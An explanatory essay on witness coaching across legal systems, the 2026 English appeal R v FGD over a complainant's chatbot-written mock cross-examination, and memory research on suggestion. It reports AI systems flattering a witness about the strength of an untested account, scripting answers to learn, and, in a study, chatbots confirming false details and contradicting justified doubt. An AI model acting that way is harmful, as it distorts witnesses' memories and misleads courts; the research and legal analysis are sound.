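*Momodou* was a criminal case, and lawyers disagree about how firmly its reasoning applies to civil cases. Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* describes coaching as strictly forbidden in both civil and criminal proceedings, while an article in the New Law Journal calls the limits of civil preparation "less than clear". The Bar Council has found no civil authority that settles the point and advises barristers to assume the same general principles apply.

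The uncertainty makes little difference to barristers, because rule C9.4 covers all their witnesses. It matters more to people outside the profession, such as a commercial trainer or a company preparing its own staff.

One practical difference is that a party in a civil case does not yet have to volunteer that a witness attended a familiarisation course, though a judge may ask. In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), the High Court required an account of the training witnesses had received.

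### Other countries and international tribunals

Australian lawyers may not coach witnesses, but they are clearly allowed to test them on the real facts. The Queensland Law Society's *Integrity of evidence* sets out the solicitors' rule, which describes coaching as advising a witness what answers to give. Solicitors may question a witness about her version of events and point out inconsistencies, but may not encourage her to depart from what she believes is true. In *Majinski v Western Australia* (2013), the state's Court of Appeal also accepted that lawyers may test a witness's account before trial. Hearsay's *Witness Training*, an article for Queensland barristers, distinguishes between "exploration and rehearsal". Barristers there must generally meet lay witnesses one at a time, according to Hearsay's *Integrity of Evidence*.

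Singapore's courts dealt with a much more blatant case in litigation involving the De La Sala family. JD Supra's *Truth be told* describes a witness who attended training sessions with other witnesses at a law firm's offices over five days. The sessions produced a script of questions he might face, with answers. He eventually conceded that it was not a record of his independent recollection. The High Court judge accepted familiarisation but held that lawyers should never put words into a witness's mouth. In 2018 the Court of Appeal, in *Ernest Ferdinand Perez De La Sala*, likewise allowed preparation so long as the evidence remained the witness's own.

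Judges at the International Criminal Court have ruled both ways on whether lawyers may discuss the evidence with witnesses before they testify. In the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, they allowed familiarisation but rejected "proofing", in which a lawyer goes through the evidence with a witness shortly before she testifies. In 2013, in the case against the Kenyan politician William Ruto, the judges let the parties prepare witnesses on the substance of their evidence, with safeguards including video recording. Jackson and Brunger (2015), who trace this change, propose basing the rules on both the witness's well-being and the integrity of the evidence.

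In international arbitration, where parties choose private decision-makers, English and American lawyers may face each other in the same case. The International Bar Association's 2013 guidelines let lawyers discuss and prepare testimony with a witness, provided that it reflects the witness's own account. English barristers still cannot rehearse it, because the Bar Council applies the domestic restrictions to them wherever the arbitration takes place, even if opposing lawyers are free of them. The regulator has informally indicated that it would not ordinarily enforce the restrictions against a barrister who is also qualified elsewhere, for example as a New York attorney, and is acting in that capacity.

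### Does the ban leave honest witnesses exposed?

American lawyers object that the English approach leaves honest witnesses unprepared for cross-examination by a professional. A truthful shop worker who has never had to answer "You weren't watching the light at all, were you?" may panic, agree to something untrue or sound evasive. The New Zealand Chief Victims Advisor's *Witness Familiarisation* (2021) gives this concern some support. It cites studies in which preparation improved the quality and reliability of evidence, and reports that witnesses in New Zealand criminal trials get almost no training about cross-examination and often struggle to testify clearly. It also suggests that fear of unethical coaching may discourage people from preparing prosecution witnesses, so a strict ban could deprive witnesses even of the help that the rules allow.

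However, much of the shop worker's difficulty comes from the form of the questioning, which she can practise on invented facts. Answering questions about a made-up warehouse theft will teach her to listen to a leading question and disagree with it. This practice won't reveal that she has the time of the accident wrong, but an English lawyer is allowed to show her the document that contradicts her without rehearsing her evidence.

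The English rules forbid repeated practice on the real facts. Such practice might help a truthful witness whom a jury would otherwise disbelieve. But it could also make a mistaken witness more convincing, and the lawyer often doesn't know which kind of witness they are preparing. This is a persuasive reason for the restriction when it applies to disputed details such as the colour of the light.

English law is less consistent when lawyers prepare written statements. They may not rehearse a witness, yet they may question her at length and draft her account. A 2022 article in Bar News, an Australian barristers' journal, expresses doubt that recent English reforms will stop this process from corrupting witnesses' memories.

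The ban also relies on witnesses being able to get familiarisation somewhere. Criminal courts have a witness service that can arrange a visit before the trial, but Cooper points out in *Witness familiarisation and special measures come of age* that civil and family courts have no equivalent, so the work falls to lawyers or paid providers. The shop worker has no lawyer of her own, and the cyclist's lawyer may leave the subject until the morning of the hearing. If the shop worker turns to a chatbot instead and does not know to ask for practice on invented facts, she will probably practise on the accident itself.

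## Can a chatbot be a witness coach?

An English trial judge decided that a chatbot can coach a witness, and stopped a rape trial because of it. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that order in *R v FGD* and sent the case back for a new trial. It did not reconsider the finding of coaching, because the prosecution did not dispute it.

### How the documents came to light

The defendant, R, stood trial at Lewes Crown Court in southern England. The complainant, C, was the only prosecution witness. The judges called C "they" to avoid identifying C. C and R had been having casual consensual sex until C ended it some weeks before the night in question. C was under the influence of alcohol and drugs that night. The prosecution argued that C would not have consented and was incapable of consenting, and that R could have seen this. R argued that he had not penetrated C or, if he had, that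 C had consented.

During cross-examination, R's barrister challenged C about where C had been at a particular time that evening. C went home, searched their cloud storage and came back the next day with screenshots. The prosecution wanted to recall C to show these to the jury, and the defence then asked for the full contents of the phone. The judge, Recorder Hay, who sat part-time, ordered a complete download and adjourned the trial for some days. Nobody had suspected C of using AI, and the download followed from C's attempt to support their own testimony.

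The download contained two documents with a summary of what C remembered, followed by a practice cross-examination with suggested answers. C said they had "put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court".

The introduction said gently that this night was "the heart of the case" and that going through it would be hard, and added, "Please make sure someone is with you or available to you today." It said a summary of everything C had shared would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The summary was followed by 24 questions under headings such as consent and capacity, physical evidence, and C's behaviour afterwards. The Court of Appeal described the questions as "highly pertinent".

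A frightened witness could easily see this as kind. But the system was also telling C that their evidence was strong before anyone had tested it. If it had seen only C's side, it could check the account for internal contradictions but not against the rest of the evidence.

### Why the trial judge stopped the case

R's barrister asked the recorder to stay (halt) the proceedings as an abuse of process, which a judge may do when a fair trial has become impossible. The barrister argued that cross-examination could not separate C's own evidence from what somebody else had supplied.

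The prosecution replied in writing that the trial could deal with the problem. At the hearing, the recorder went through the questions one by one with the prosecution's barrister and concluded that they were evidence of coaching, "whether or not done by AI or someone else". The barrister accepted that ruling and seemed to give up the rest of the argument too, saying that the only way forward might be "to proceed, essentially by not proceeding".

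The recorder could see no remedy once coaching had taken place and stayed the case. He relied on the ban on witness training in *Momodou*, although the trial judge in that case had refused to stop the trial of the two main defendants. He also said that coaching could amount to an attempt to pervert the course of justice, a serious crime. The Court of Appeal did not take up that remark.

### Why the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial

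On appeal, Paul Jarvis KC argued for the prosecution that even if the documents were coaching, the recorder should have asked whether anything short of a stay could make the trial fair. Jarvis suggested that the recorder could have given the defence time to investigate, started again with a new jury, or even excluded C's evidence. He could also have let the jury read the documents, had C cross-examined about them, and then strongly warned the jury.

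R's barrister replied that excluding the evidence of the only prosecution witness would end the case anyway. He said a warning would not help either, because the suggested answers concerned the central points of C's evidence and the jury could not tell how much the suggestions had influenced it.

The appeal judges agreed with Jarvis. A stay is a last resort, and they could not tell from the recorder's reasons which alternatives he had considered. They gave two reasons why the problem could be dealt with at trial.

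One was the recorded police interview, which the jury watched in place of live questioning by the prosecution, as is usual in such cases. C had given the interview shortly after going to the police, apparently some years before the trial and long before using AI. C had also sent texts to friends at the time. The court reasoned that if those dates were right, AI could not have contaminated C's evidence in chief, and only the answers in cross-examination needed checking.

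The other reason was that everything the AI "coach" provided was in writing, and the jury could read it. Coaching normally happens in private, so the court cannot find out what the coach suggested.

The defence could compare what C told the police, what the system suggested, and what C said in court. If a detail is in the police interview, the AI did not introduce it. If it first appears in a suggested answer and then in C's testimony, R's barrister can ask C where it came from. The comparison isn't perfect, since a detail may be missing from the interview only because the police did not ask about it. But the jury in *Momodou* had less evidence, because nobody had recorded the training discussions.

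However, the written record is less complete than the judges made it sound. The documents show what the system wrote to C, but the Court of Appeal acknowledged that it did not know what prompts C had typed. QLS Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) describes the suggested answers as drawn from the complainant's statement, which may be true, but the judgment does not establish it. Without the prompts, a new detail in a suggested answer could be something C remembered and typed in or something the system made up.

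The interview is a firmer reason, but many witnesses have given no such interview. Suppose the shop worker opens a chatbot the evening after the crash, before anyone has taken her statement. There is then no earlier account to compare with the statement she later signs, which may already contain the chatbot's suggestions. The law firm Dechert similarly warns that the facts that saved this prosecution will not always be present.

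A retrial also creates a difficulty that the judgment does not discuss. C has now answered the defence's real questions in court, which is closer to the second cross-examination than any practice a chatbot could offer. Every retrial gives witnesses such practice, and English law tolerates it because the alternative is to abandon the case.

### A collapsed trial?

The Court of Appeal told the Crown Court to list the case within two weeks and to hold the retrial at the earliest opportunity. Human Events' *UK rape trial collapses after accuser admits using AI chatbot* (2026) appeared on 28 July, nearly eight weeks after the appeal judges had revived the prosecution. The Law Gazette also wrote that the trial had "collapsed", but it reported the reversal and the retrial order. The first trial ended early, but the prosecution continued, and a reader who sees only the headline may wrongly conclude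 that a complainant's use of AI lets a defendant go free. No outlet appears to have reported the result of the retrial.

### What the case decides

The appeal judges held narrowly that the recorder was wrong to find that R could not have a fair trial or, alternatively, that no reasonable judge could have stayed the case as he did. Judges in later cases will have to consider the lesser remedies before stopping a trial over AI coaching, and the appeal judges asked barristers on both sides to raise each remedy explicitly.

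Slaughter and May, another law firm, writes that the court answered the question of whether the documents were coaching "in the affirmative", and Peters & Peters' *Don't prompt the witness* (2026) reports that the court "agreed" with the recorder on this point. The judges did write as though the documents were coaching, but they heard only one side because, as Dechert correctly notes, Jarvis never argued otherwise. English courts do not generally treat a point as binding precedent when the parties conceded it without argument, so a future witness could still argue that a particular AI conversation was not coaching.

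That argument would probably fail for documents like these. Giving a witness twenty-four questions on the real facts, each with an answer to learn, is what English lawyers mean by coaching. The ban exists to protect the evidence, whoever or whatever does the coaching. The argument would be much stronger for a witness who asked a chatbot only what happens after the oath, or who practised on the imaginary warehouse theft.

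R's defence lawyers did not accept that AI had produced the documents and thought they might have come from a real person. The appeal judges simply assumed that AI had generated them in response to C's prompts. The retrial could therefore involve a dispute over whether the coach was AI or a real person.

The most widely quoted passage comes after the judges had allowed the appeal. They said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. This is strong advice, but it does not make it an offence for a witness to use AI, or make the witness's evidence automatically inadmissible.

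Several reports made the judgment sound like a ban. Dechert says witnesses "should not use AI in preparing to give evidence", whether oral or written. A picture caption in Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reads "Witnesses should not use it". Eastern Eye reported that the court warned witnesses against using tools "such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini", but the judgment names no product.

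Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to prohibited witness coaching* gives a narrower reading, that witnesses should not use AI to prepare the *substance* of their evidence. It leaves room for AI in familiarisation sessions on a neutral topic. Bond Solon sells witness training, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the narrower reading fits the law better than a total ban does. Nothing in the judgment suggests that an explanation of how a courtroom works counts as coaching just because AI wrote it.

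For a law firm, though, the blunt version is sensible advice to give a client. A witness who starts by asking a chatbot about the oath can be rehearsing her evidence with it ten minutes later, without her lawyer there to stop her. Peters & Peters recommends telling witnesses not to use AI to "rehearse, refine or test" their evidence, which makes clear what they should avoid. The firm also recommends keeping a record of the warning.

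### "Forbidden in all jurisdictions"

The Court of Appeal began its legal discussion with "Witness training is forbidden in all jurisdictions." This is wrong if it means all countries, since American law allows rehearsal.

The judges may instead have meant "jurisdiction" as English lawyers often use it, for a branch of the court system such as the criminal, civil or family courts. Peters & Peters reads the sentence that way and concludes that civil lawyers should pay attention to the case too. On this reading the sentence is much closer to the truth, but the only authority the judges cited for it was *Momodou*, and how far that case applies in civil cases is unsettled.

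### The same documents under American rules

An American prosecutor could have prepared much of this material for C without breaking any rule. The 24 questions, the headings and the advice to have someone nearby would all count as ordinary preparation under the American Bar Association's Opinion 508 and the Restatement.

The suggested answers are harder to judge. Suppose the shop worker's chatbot asks how she could see the traffic light from the till, and suggests the reply "I had a clear view through the front window." If she had already said this in clumsier words, the chatbot has reworded her answer, which an American lawyer is allowed to do. But if she doesn't remember looking through the window, a lawyer who knows that and still encourages her to give the answer is helping her testify falsely.

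American lawyers would therefore need the prompts, which the English judges never saw, because only comparing what C typed with the chatbot's replies would show whether the answers were C's own. An English court doesn't need to make that comparison because it objects to the rehearsal itself.

Since C used the system without a lawyer, the American conduct rules would not apply. American courts would usually let the defence cross-examine C about the documents, which is one of the steps Jarvis proposed.

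American evidence law also closely parallels the court's reasoning about the police interview. In federal trials, if a lawyer suggests that a witness is testifying under a recent improper influence, the other side can introduce earlier statements in which the witness said the same thing. The Supreme Court held in *Tome v. United States* (1995) that such a statement must have been made before the alleged influence began. C's interview would easily pass that test. An American judge seems very unlikely to end a prosecution over documents that the prosecutor could largely have written.

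### What has happened since

The Court of Appeal thought the case was "unlikely to be an isolated example". It suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council, the Crown Prosecution Service and the committee that writes the rules of criminal procedure should consider how to regulate AI in criminal cases. None appears to have since published anything about witnesses who use AI to prepare.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met eight days after the judgment. Its *Minutes* (2026) record discussion of matters including expert witnesses and second-class post, but not witnesses' use of AI, although Jarvis and one of the appeal judges, Mr Justice Griffiths, are members and attended. The committee had little time to prepare a proposal before the meeting, and it planned further meetings for July and October.

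Older Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance tells prosecutors to meet all witnesses before they give evidence and to help them prepare for cross-examination. C should therefore have had some human help, within the limits of English law, but the judgment does not record whether anyone gave it.

Police leaders have restricted AI use by their own officers. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that forces in England and Wales were told in August 2026 to pause some uses of generative AI, including for preparing court statements. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) tells officers not to use Microsoft's Copilot on evidential material without specific approval. Neither measure would have affected C, who was using AI privately.

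A second appeal, *R v Gibson*, decided in September, shows why the police are worried. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how an officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a victim personal statement, which is used in sentencing to show how a crime affected the victim. He told it to aim for "the highest sentence" and to make a judge weep. The court called this "deplorable" but did not change the sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had given in the interview.

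In *Gibson*, the instructions in the officer's prompt made his purpose obvious. C's prompts are missing, so C's purpose is unclear. C may have asked only what to expect in court and received suggested answers without requesting them, or may have asked for help sounding more convincing.

Reform has got further in civil cases. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, writes that a Civil Justice Council working group recommended in its final report that fact witnesses should declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their written statements. The declaration would not ban any tool. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* complain that "influencing" is unclear and could cover even routine research. The proposal concerns written statements, so a witness who honestly signed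 one and later practised with a chatbot would have nothing to declare.

No victims' group appears to have responded publicly to *FGD*, but the judges raised a concern about complainants. English police do not routinely search a complainant's whole phone. They need a reasonable line of enquiry, and the search must be proportionate. The judges were uneasy about how broad the order against C had been, even though it turned up relevant evidence. They also warned that in sexual cases a complainant's use of AI could open new lines of enquiry and lead to a more intrusive search, and that some tools might make private information public.

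That is a good reason to warn complainants before they type anything. But a warning does not replace the help C was looking for. C faced hostile questions about an alleged rape, years after reporting it, and the judgment discourages using AI but includes no guidance on where else such a witness can practise. When prosecutors give the warning, they could also offer familiarisation using invented facts.

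## Can rehearsal change what an honest witness remembers?

In laboratory experiments, rehearsal can change what an honest witness remembers, especially when the questions contain false details or the questioner approves of false answers. Psychologists had been running relevant experiments for thirty years by the time Lord Justice Judge gave his warning in *Momodou*.

The experiments measure several things that people tend to confuse. The shop worker's accuracy is how much of what she says is true, and her confidence is how sure she feels of it. She is consistent if her October account matches her June one, and persuasive if a jury believes her. A month of practice can improve her confidence, consistency and persuasiveness while her accuracy stays the same or gets worse. Someone who hears her answers become smoother cannot tell whether they are also becoming more accurate.

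### How a question changes the answer

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb that described the collision. Estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed into" each other, 34.0 when it said "hit", and 31.8 when it said "contacted". The real speeds had much less influence. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimate for a crash at 20 miles per hour was slightly higher than for one of the crashes at 40.

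A student unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 mph might have taken the verb as a hint, without any change in memory. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with 150 students and a film of a multiple-car crash. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

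Loftus and Palmer proposed that people combine what they saw with what they learn afterwards, until they can't tell which source a detail came from. Their result fits that explanation, although some students may have ticked "yes" because they reasoned that a smash breaks glass. In a trial, either mistake would lead a witness to testify to broken glass that wasn't there. Still, most students in the "smashed" group (34 of 50) answered correctly.

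A practice question that mentions "the red light" could supply the colour to the shop worker in the same way.

### Confidence without new facts

A practice session can do harm even if nobody introduces a false detail. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981), in *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, staged a theft in front of 80 people who did not know it was an experiment. The witnesses then tried to pick out the thief from a set of photographs, which did not always include him or her. Someone playing a prosecutor then briefed half of the witnesses who had identified the thief and half of those who had chosen an innocent person, suggesting that they rehearse answers to questions they might face in cross-examination.

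The briefed witnesses rated themselves as more confident that they had identified the thief, and most of the increase came from witnesses who were wrong. A witness's confidence gave some indication of whether she was right only if she had not been briefed. The researchers then showed cross-examinations of 38 of the witnesses to 152 mock jurors, who were more likely to vote guilty when the witness had been briefed.

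All the witnesses had made their choice before the briefing, so it could not have affected the accuracy of the identification, but it did affect how sure they felt and what the jurors decided. The experiment was small, and the jurors watched only nine witnesses who were both mistaken and briefed. It also doesn't explain why the mistaken witnesses gained so much confidence. Perhaps people who prepare to defend an answer look for reasons it is right and stop looking for reasons it might be wrong.

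Later research found confidence to be a better sign of accuracy than earlier work had suggested. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy: A New Synthesis*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that confidence can be a good guide when police run the first identification properly and record the witness's confidence at that point. Confidence at trial is less informative, because months of preparation and encouragement may have raised it. This is a good reason to record how sure the shop worker is about the light before anyone helps her practise.

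AI systems can be very encouraging, as the one in *R v FGD* was to C. Psychologists have repeatedly found that witnesses become more confident when somebody confirms that they identified the right suspect. Praise from a chatbot could well have a similar effect on a witness practising her answers.

### A chatbot built to mislead

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tested how a chatbot's questions and comments affect memory. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. One group took a memory test without any prior questioning. Before taking it, the others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these groups used an online survey, another a chatbot with a fixed script, and the last a generative chatbot, based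 on GPT-4, that also commented on their answers. One misleading question asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted in the memory test, first in the same session and then a week later.

| What happened before the memory test | Same session | A week later |
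|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

In the first session, people who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as people who had not been questioned. A week later their rate had barely changed, but the rate in the unquestioned group had nearly doubled, so the ratio had fallen below two to one. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who had not used a chatbot were confusing the video with later suggestions or with their own imagination. The first memory test may itself have suggested false details, because everyone had to say whether they had seen, for example, a robber with a tattoo, when none of the robbers had one.

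The researchers designed the generative chatbot to mislead. They told GPT-4 to say that an answer fit the evidence if it was correct or if it accepted the false detail in one of the five misleading questions. If an answer contradicted the facts, GPT-4 was to reply that it did not fit the evidence or what most people had said. In practice, the chatbot also contradicted a participant who was rightly unsure whether any robber had a tattoo. It replied that this did not match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. The researchers had also introduced the system as a police chatbot, which may have made its invented records more believable.

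Chan and colleagues link their results to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users, which could explain why a chatbot would confirm a false memory the user already had. It doesn't explain the tattoo case, where the chatbot argued against a participant's justified doubt. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to confirm five false details and no police records to cite. QLS Proctor uses the study to warn Australian lawyers about witnesses who rehearse with AI, but does not mention that the researchers had told the chatbot to confirm false answers.

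GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models might invent evidence less often, or more convincingly, and this experiment cannot show which. However, the survey and scripted chatbot results did not depend on a model's replies. Fixed misleading questions were enough to raise the rate of false memories, and such questions would be a risk in a practice session whichever model wrote them.

Chan and colleagues report that people who used the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who faced no questioning, but this partly reflects that the chatbot users accepted more false details. Each false detail a person accepted got a confidence score of 1 to 3, yet the unquestioned group averaged only 0.475, so the average must have included zeros for false details that people had not accepted. The result therefore does not show that chatbot users were twice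 as sure of each false detail they accepted. Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between the groups.

People with less experience with chatbots were more likely to form false memories. Whether they found the AI trustworthy made no significant difference, so a general warning not to trust chatbots may not protect a witness.

Much of the same team ran a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), using an article instead of a crime video. They divided 180 people into five groups. After reading the article, one group did nothing more, one read an honest summary, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them further. People who had talked to the misleading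 chatbot were also the least confident in what they remembered, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. In the 2024 experiment, people's confidence did not fall, perhaps because the chatbot had often praised their false answers.

Neither experiment compared the chatbot with a human interviewer who made the same false suggestions. The results therefore can't show that AI's capacity to distort human memory is "unprecedented", as the MIT Media Lab, where the research was based, concludes.

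### A chatbot that only asks

Questions can also help preserve a memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) showed 90 adults a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 gave a brief account to a human interviewer, 30 typed one to a chatbot called ChatCharlie, and 30 gave no account. ChatCharlie was a prototype that followed police guidance on first interviews. It asked simple questions and stored the answers, and it did not use generative AI. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

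Dando and Adam scored these interviews against a list of 111 details. People who had used ChatCharlie recalled an average of 56.7 details correctly, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to an interviewer and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. Both groups that gave an early account were also more accurate than the group that gave none. About 89% of what the ChatCharlie group said was correct, compared with 85% for the group that gave no early account. People's confidence did not predict their accuracy.

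Dando and Adam's averages also contradict their claim that early accounts reduced confabulations (reported details that were not in the video at all). People who had talked to a human interviewer produced the most confabulations, an average of 1.63 each, and those who had given no early account produced the fewest, an average of 0.73. These numbers are very small, and the finding that people recalled more correct details does not depend on them.

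These people gave one account while the memory was fresh, and nobody was preparing them for hostile questions. The shop worker would come closest to this if she wrote down her memories on the evening of the crash, prompted by questions like "What happened next?" If she waits five months to do this, she may strengthen a memory that has already changed.

Even when practice questions are neutral, recalling some details of an event can make related details harder to remember later. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. Dando and Adam describe the evidence from eyewitness studies as very mixed. If the effect applies to the shop worker, practising her answers about the light every evening could make it harder for her to remember the position of the bike.

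### Does preparation protect accuracy under cross-examination?

An unprepared witness may also give less accurate evidence, because cross-examination can push her away from a correct answer. *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011) reports a study in which 22 students watched a video of a staged theft and a trainee barrister cross-examined them about four weeks later. The barrister tried to change their accounts on four points, and 73% of the students changed their answers on at least one. They changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones.

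The wording of the questions also matters. *Rethinking Leading* (2015), an article on English trial practice, distinguishes directive leading questions from non-directive ones. "The van had its headlights on, didn't it?" is directive, because it makes a statement and asks the witness to agree. "Did the van have its headlights on?" is non-directive. The article cites an experiment in which adults answered directive questions less accurately. The wider evidence is mixed, and in some experiments leading questions did no harm or even helped witnesses correct a mistake.

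Researchers have tried to protect witnesses by telling them in advance what cross-examination is like. Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012), in *Evidence in Court*, had 60 people watch a crime and then face a practising barrister in a mock courtroom. The half who had received a booklet about cross-examination gave more correct answers and made fewer errors than the others. In England such a booklet would count as familiarisation.

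Gous and Wheatcroft (2020), in *Directive Leading Questions and Preparation Technique Effects on Witness Accuracy*, did not find the same benefit. They showed 60 people a video of a hit-and-run, which is close to what the shop worker saw. Some received a booklet, some did a rapport-building exercise, and the rest had no preparation. Neither form of preparation improved accuracy. Each group was split between two styles of questioning, leaving only about ten people in each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The 2012 experiment was the same size, and its positive result may be partly due to chance. *Rethinking Leading* had already cautioned that there was too little research to say whether such findings would hold up.

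The instructions a witness receives can even make recall less accurate. Cooke and Wheatcroft (2026, *Enhancing police interviews*) compared verbal instructions, rapport-building and no special preparation in an online experiment with 198 adults. With verbal instructions, people aged 18 to 33 recalled events less accurately and confabulated more. People who received the instructions were also more confident than the rapport group when answering directive leading questions.

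There is better evidence that preparation helps children, who are especially likely to give in to suggestions. In *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, 94% of children aged six to eleven agreed with at least one of seven false suggestions from barristers. They agreed less often with help from a registered intermediary, a professional who helps vulnerable witnesses communicate. Courts sometimes make special arrangements for children's direct evidence, as Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne noted in *Disorder in the courtroom* (2012), but children may still have to answer the other side's questions.

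Righarts, O'Neill and Zajac tested a short practice session in which children answered cross-examination questions about an unrelated topic and received feedback on their responses. In a later test of this method, 132 children aged six to eleven took part in a staged event. Researchers questioned them a day or two afterwards and cross-examined them six to eight weeks later. Children who had practised a week before the cross-examination did better than those who had not, even on kinds of challenges they had not practised.

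This strongly supports the English approach of practising on invented facts, because the children learned to resist pressure without rehearsing their memories of the event. It is uncertain whether adults would benefit as much, and the conflicting results from the booklets don't settle the question.

The same practice may also help a witness who is lying. In another experiment, children played computer games with a parent, who then coached them to lie about two of the activities. When researchers first questioned them, 79 children told at least one of the lies. Half of these children had the practice session before they were cross-examined. It helped them stay accurate about what had really happened, but it also appeared to help them keep up the lies. Practice could presumably also make an honest shop worker more consistent in a mistaken answer about a red light.

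### How far do these results apply to real witnesses?

The experiments raise little concern about an AI system that explains cross-examination or runs a practice session on an imaginary warehouse theft. Neither needs to involve the shop worker's memory of the crash, and the research on children suggests that practice on unrelated facts could help her. The ChatCharlie experiment supports asking her open questions about the crash, if she answers them soon after it and the system does not comment on her answers. A generative assistant is harder to predict because it writes its own follow-up questions and may praise an answer unprompted.

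Pointed questions about the real facts are riskier. A system playing the van driver's lawyer has to put a version of events to the shop worker, and that version may be wrong. It could be less suggestive by asking "What colour was the light?" before mentioning a colour, but a realistic mock cross-examination can't consist entirely of open questions. Feedback on the facts is more dangerous, since the generative chatbot that confirmed false answers produced more false memories than the one that only asked questions. Advice to sound more confident deserves similar caution, because a briefing made the mistaken witnesses in the 1981 experiment much more confident.

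The AI system gave C a written model answer to learn, which none of these experiments did with an adult. A model answer is probably no safer than a misleading question, because it can contain as much false information and the witness has more reason to repeat it.

Laboratory results may underestimate the risk to someone who prepares for weeks. The chatbot experiments involved a single conversation and followed people for a week at most, whereas the shop worker could return to the same questions dozens of times over several months. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated suggestions made people more likely to remember the suggested detail. They also describe a combined analysis of eight studies in which researchers tried to implant a memory of an entire event, and about 30% of the 423 participants formed a false memory. The rate rose to 46% when researchers included information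 about the person in the suggestion, asked them to imagine the event, and didn't show a photograph. Some of these conditions would also be present if an AI system had the shop worker's story and asked her to picture herself back at the till.

Other differences might make real witnesses harder to mislead. Most participants watched a video of strangers and had nothing at stake if they got a detail wrong. The shop worker was there, will testify under oath, and knows that her answer could decide the case. The staged theft in the 1981 experiment came closer to real life, because the witnesses believed they had seen a crime, but they too prepared only briefly.

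The kind of detail also matters. The false memories in the 2024 experiment concerned things like a tattoo and how the robbers had arrived, which people could easily have overlooked in a short video. The colour of a traffic light, seen for a moment by someone serving a customer, is a similar detail. Her memory of the collision itself is much less likely to change. For the same reason, these results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could alter a complainant's memory of the central events of an alleged rape.

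Testing this on witnesses in real cases would risk damaging the evidence, but researchers could stage an event and have volunteers spend several weeks preparing to testify about it in a mock trial. Some would prepare with a current AI assistant behaving as it normally does, and others with a lawyer or on their own. No such experiment appears to have been published.

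## Should a witness learn the law before giving an account?

The memory experiments mostly used false details, but even an accurate explanation of the law can change an account, because it shows the listener which fact is missing from it. A witness with nothing at stake should therefore usually describe what she saw before anyone tells her what each side has to prove. A party has a stronger reason to hear the law early, since he needs it to decide whether to sue or settle.

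### The lecture in *Anatomy of a Murder*

American lawyers call the problem "the lecture", after a scene in the novel and film *Anatomy of a Murder*. The novelist had defended an army lieutenant, Coleman Peterson, in the Michigan murder case behind the story (Milhizer, 2022). In the story, Lieutenant Manion has shot Barney Quill, the man he accuses of raping his wife. His lawyer, Paul Biegler, visits him in jail and goes through the possible defences to murder before Manion has given his full account. This leaves a legal excuse as Manion's best hope, and Biegler asks him what his excuse is.

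The Bar Association of San Francisco's *How to Ethically Prepare a Witness* quotes an exchange in which Manion tells Biegler he must have been mad. Biegler shakes his head and replies that bad temper is no excuse. Manion tries again, saying, "I mean I must have been crazy. Am I getting warmer?" On his way out, Biegler tells Manion to see if he can remember "just how crazy" he was.

Clifford Law Offices' *Lawyers, ethics and testimony* concludes that Biegler broke the rule against helping a witness to testify falsely, since a lawyer may not even hint at an untrue answer. The Bar Association of San Francisco is more cautious. It agrees that a lawyer may generally tell a client the law, but thinks Biegler's lecture arguably suggested facts to fabricate and that his facial expressions were even more suggestive. Without the headshake and the parting remark, Biegler would only have given an accurate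 summary of the law of murder, but Manion could still have worked out from it that his defense required him to have been insane.

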